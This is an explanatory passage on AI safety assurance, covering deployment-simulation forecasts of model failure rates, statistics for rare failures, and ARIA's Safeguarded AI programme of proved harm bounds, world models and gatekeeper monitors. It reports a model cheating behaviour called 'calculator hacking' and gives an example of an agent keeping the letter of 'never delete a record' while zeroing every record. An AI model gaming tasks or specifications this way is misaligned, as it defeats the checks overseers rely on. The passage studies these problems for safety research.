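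In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues simulated deployment by having new OpenAI models continue conversations from earlier deployments. They then compared the resulting forecasts with what happened after release. For 13 large changes in how often models gave disallowed answers, the simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall 12 times, compared with 7 times for a set of deliberately difficult prompts. Overall, the simulation was no better than assuming that each rate would stay the same, partly because many rates hardly changed.

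The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 was for a form of cheating called "calculator hacking". The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, and the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the simulated and real environments. A larger sample would not have helped, and a narrow confidence interval around the forecast would have missed the real rate.

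A forecast of zero makes the ratio between forecast and result meaningless. One way to avoid this is to replace the failure rate k/n, for k failures in n runs, with (k + ½)/(n + 1). For no failures in 3,000 runs, this gives 0.017%, about a sixth of the upper bound of 0.1%. The adjustment is reasonable for comparing forecasts, but reporting only the adjusted figure would make the test look more reassuring than it was.

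In September 2026, OpenAI began to publish failing runs more systematically, releasing *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with six reports on unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. Such reports can show that a failure is possible and how it happens, but they do not give the failure rate unless they also state how many runs OpenAI examined.

### Proved bounds on the probability of harm

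Testing becomes impractical when the acceptable failure rate is very low. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, testing this target would take 3 billion flight hours without a catastrophe, or about 340 years for a thousand aircraft flying continuously.

This is a strong argument for proving a bound instead. ARIA, a British government research funding agency, started its Safeguarded AI programme to give AI the kind of quantitative safety guarantees that people expect of nuclear power and passenger aviation. A "gatekeeper" AI system would understand and reduce the risks of other AI agents.

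Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, describes such a guarantee as having three parts. The first is a mathematical model of the system and its environment, often called a world model. The second is a specification, such as an upper bound on the probability of a harmful outcome compared with doing nothing. For the controller of a power grid, this comparison would leave out blackouts that would have happened anyway. The third is a certificate, such as a barrier function or a supermartingale, which proves that the system meets the specification in the model. An AI can search for the certificate without anyone having to trust the AI, because a small, separate program checks the result.

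The objection is that the proof moves the risk into the world model and the specification. Let ε be the proved bound, and let δ be the probability that the model or the specification is wrong in a way that matters. Harm can occur either while both are right, which has a probability of at most ε, or while one of them is wrong, which has a probability of at most δ. So

Pr(harm) ≤ ε + δ.

If ε is one in a billion and δ is 1%, the bound on the probability of harm is still about 1%, and a better proof would not improve it. The proof also doesn't give a value for δ. A specification can be wrong in simple ways. For example, an agent can follow the rule "never delete a record" and still overwrite every record with zeros. Nobody has a world model that predicts what millions of people will do with an assistant's answers.

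Ammann accepts much of this. The thesis states that as proofs get larger, trust concentrates in the specifications and assumptions, so people need to audit these with particular care. The programme is funding tools that look for hidden assumptions and counterexamples. Its goals also include world models that can represent unknown probabilities, so that a proof covers a whole range of values, and monitors that check during operation whether observations still fit the model. Another reply is that tests also rest on assumptions, as the 21-fold error in the forecast of calculator hacking shows, while a proof at least requires someone to write its assumptions down.

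How convincing this is depends on the system. Ammann's main precedent is seL4, the verified core of an operating system, which withstood sustained attacks in a US defence project, including on a manned helicopter. Such a program has a precise specification, and engineers can examine the few assumptions about the hardware one by one, so δ may be small. For a general-purpose agent, δ is probably much larger than any ε worth proving, and monitoring helps only if it reveals the mismatch before harm occurs. It still makes sense to prove what is provable about such an agent's surroundings, for instance that the agent has no route to the production database, and to use tests mainly to look for mistakes in the assumptions.

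ARIA has narrowed the programme. It cancelled a planned team for machine-learning research and moved the £18 million for that work to the mathematical tools. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained that it did so because general AI models were improving faster than expected and would probably acquire the necessary skills anyway. Ammann, who has since become director, writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

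According to the web page for ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the £59 million programme now focuses its applications on cybersecurity and has dropped a planned second round of funding for physical systems such as energy grids. Its tools should still be able to express specifications that bound the probability of harm. The programme runs until the end of 2027. Its latest funding call, open until 1 July 2026, had one track for teams that build and verify security-critical components and another for adversarial evaluation.
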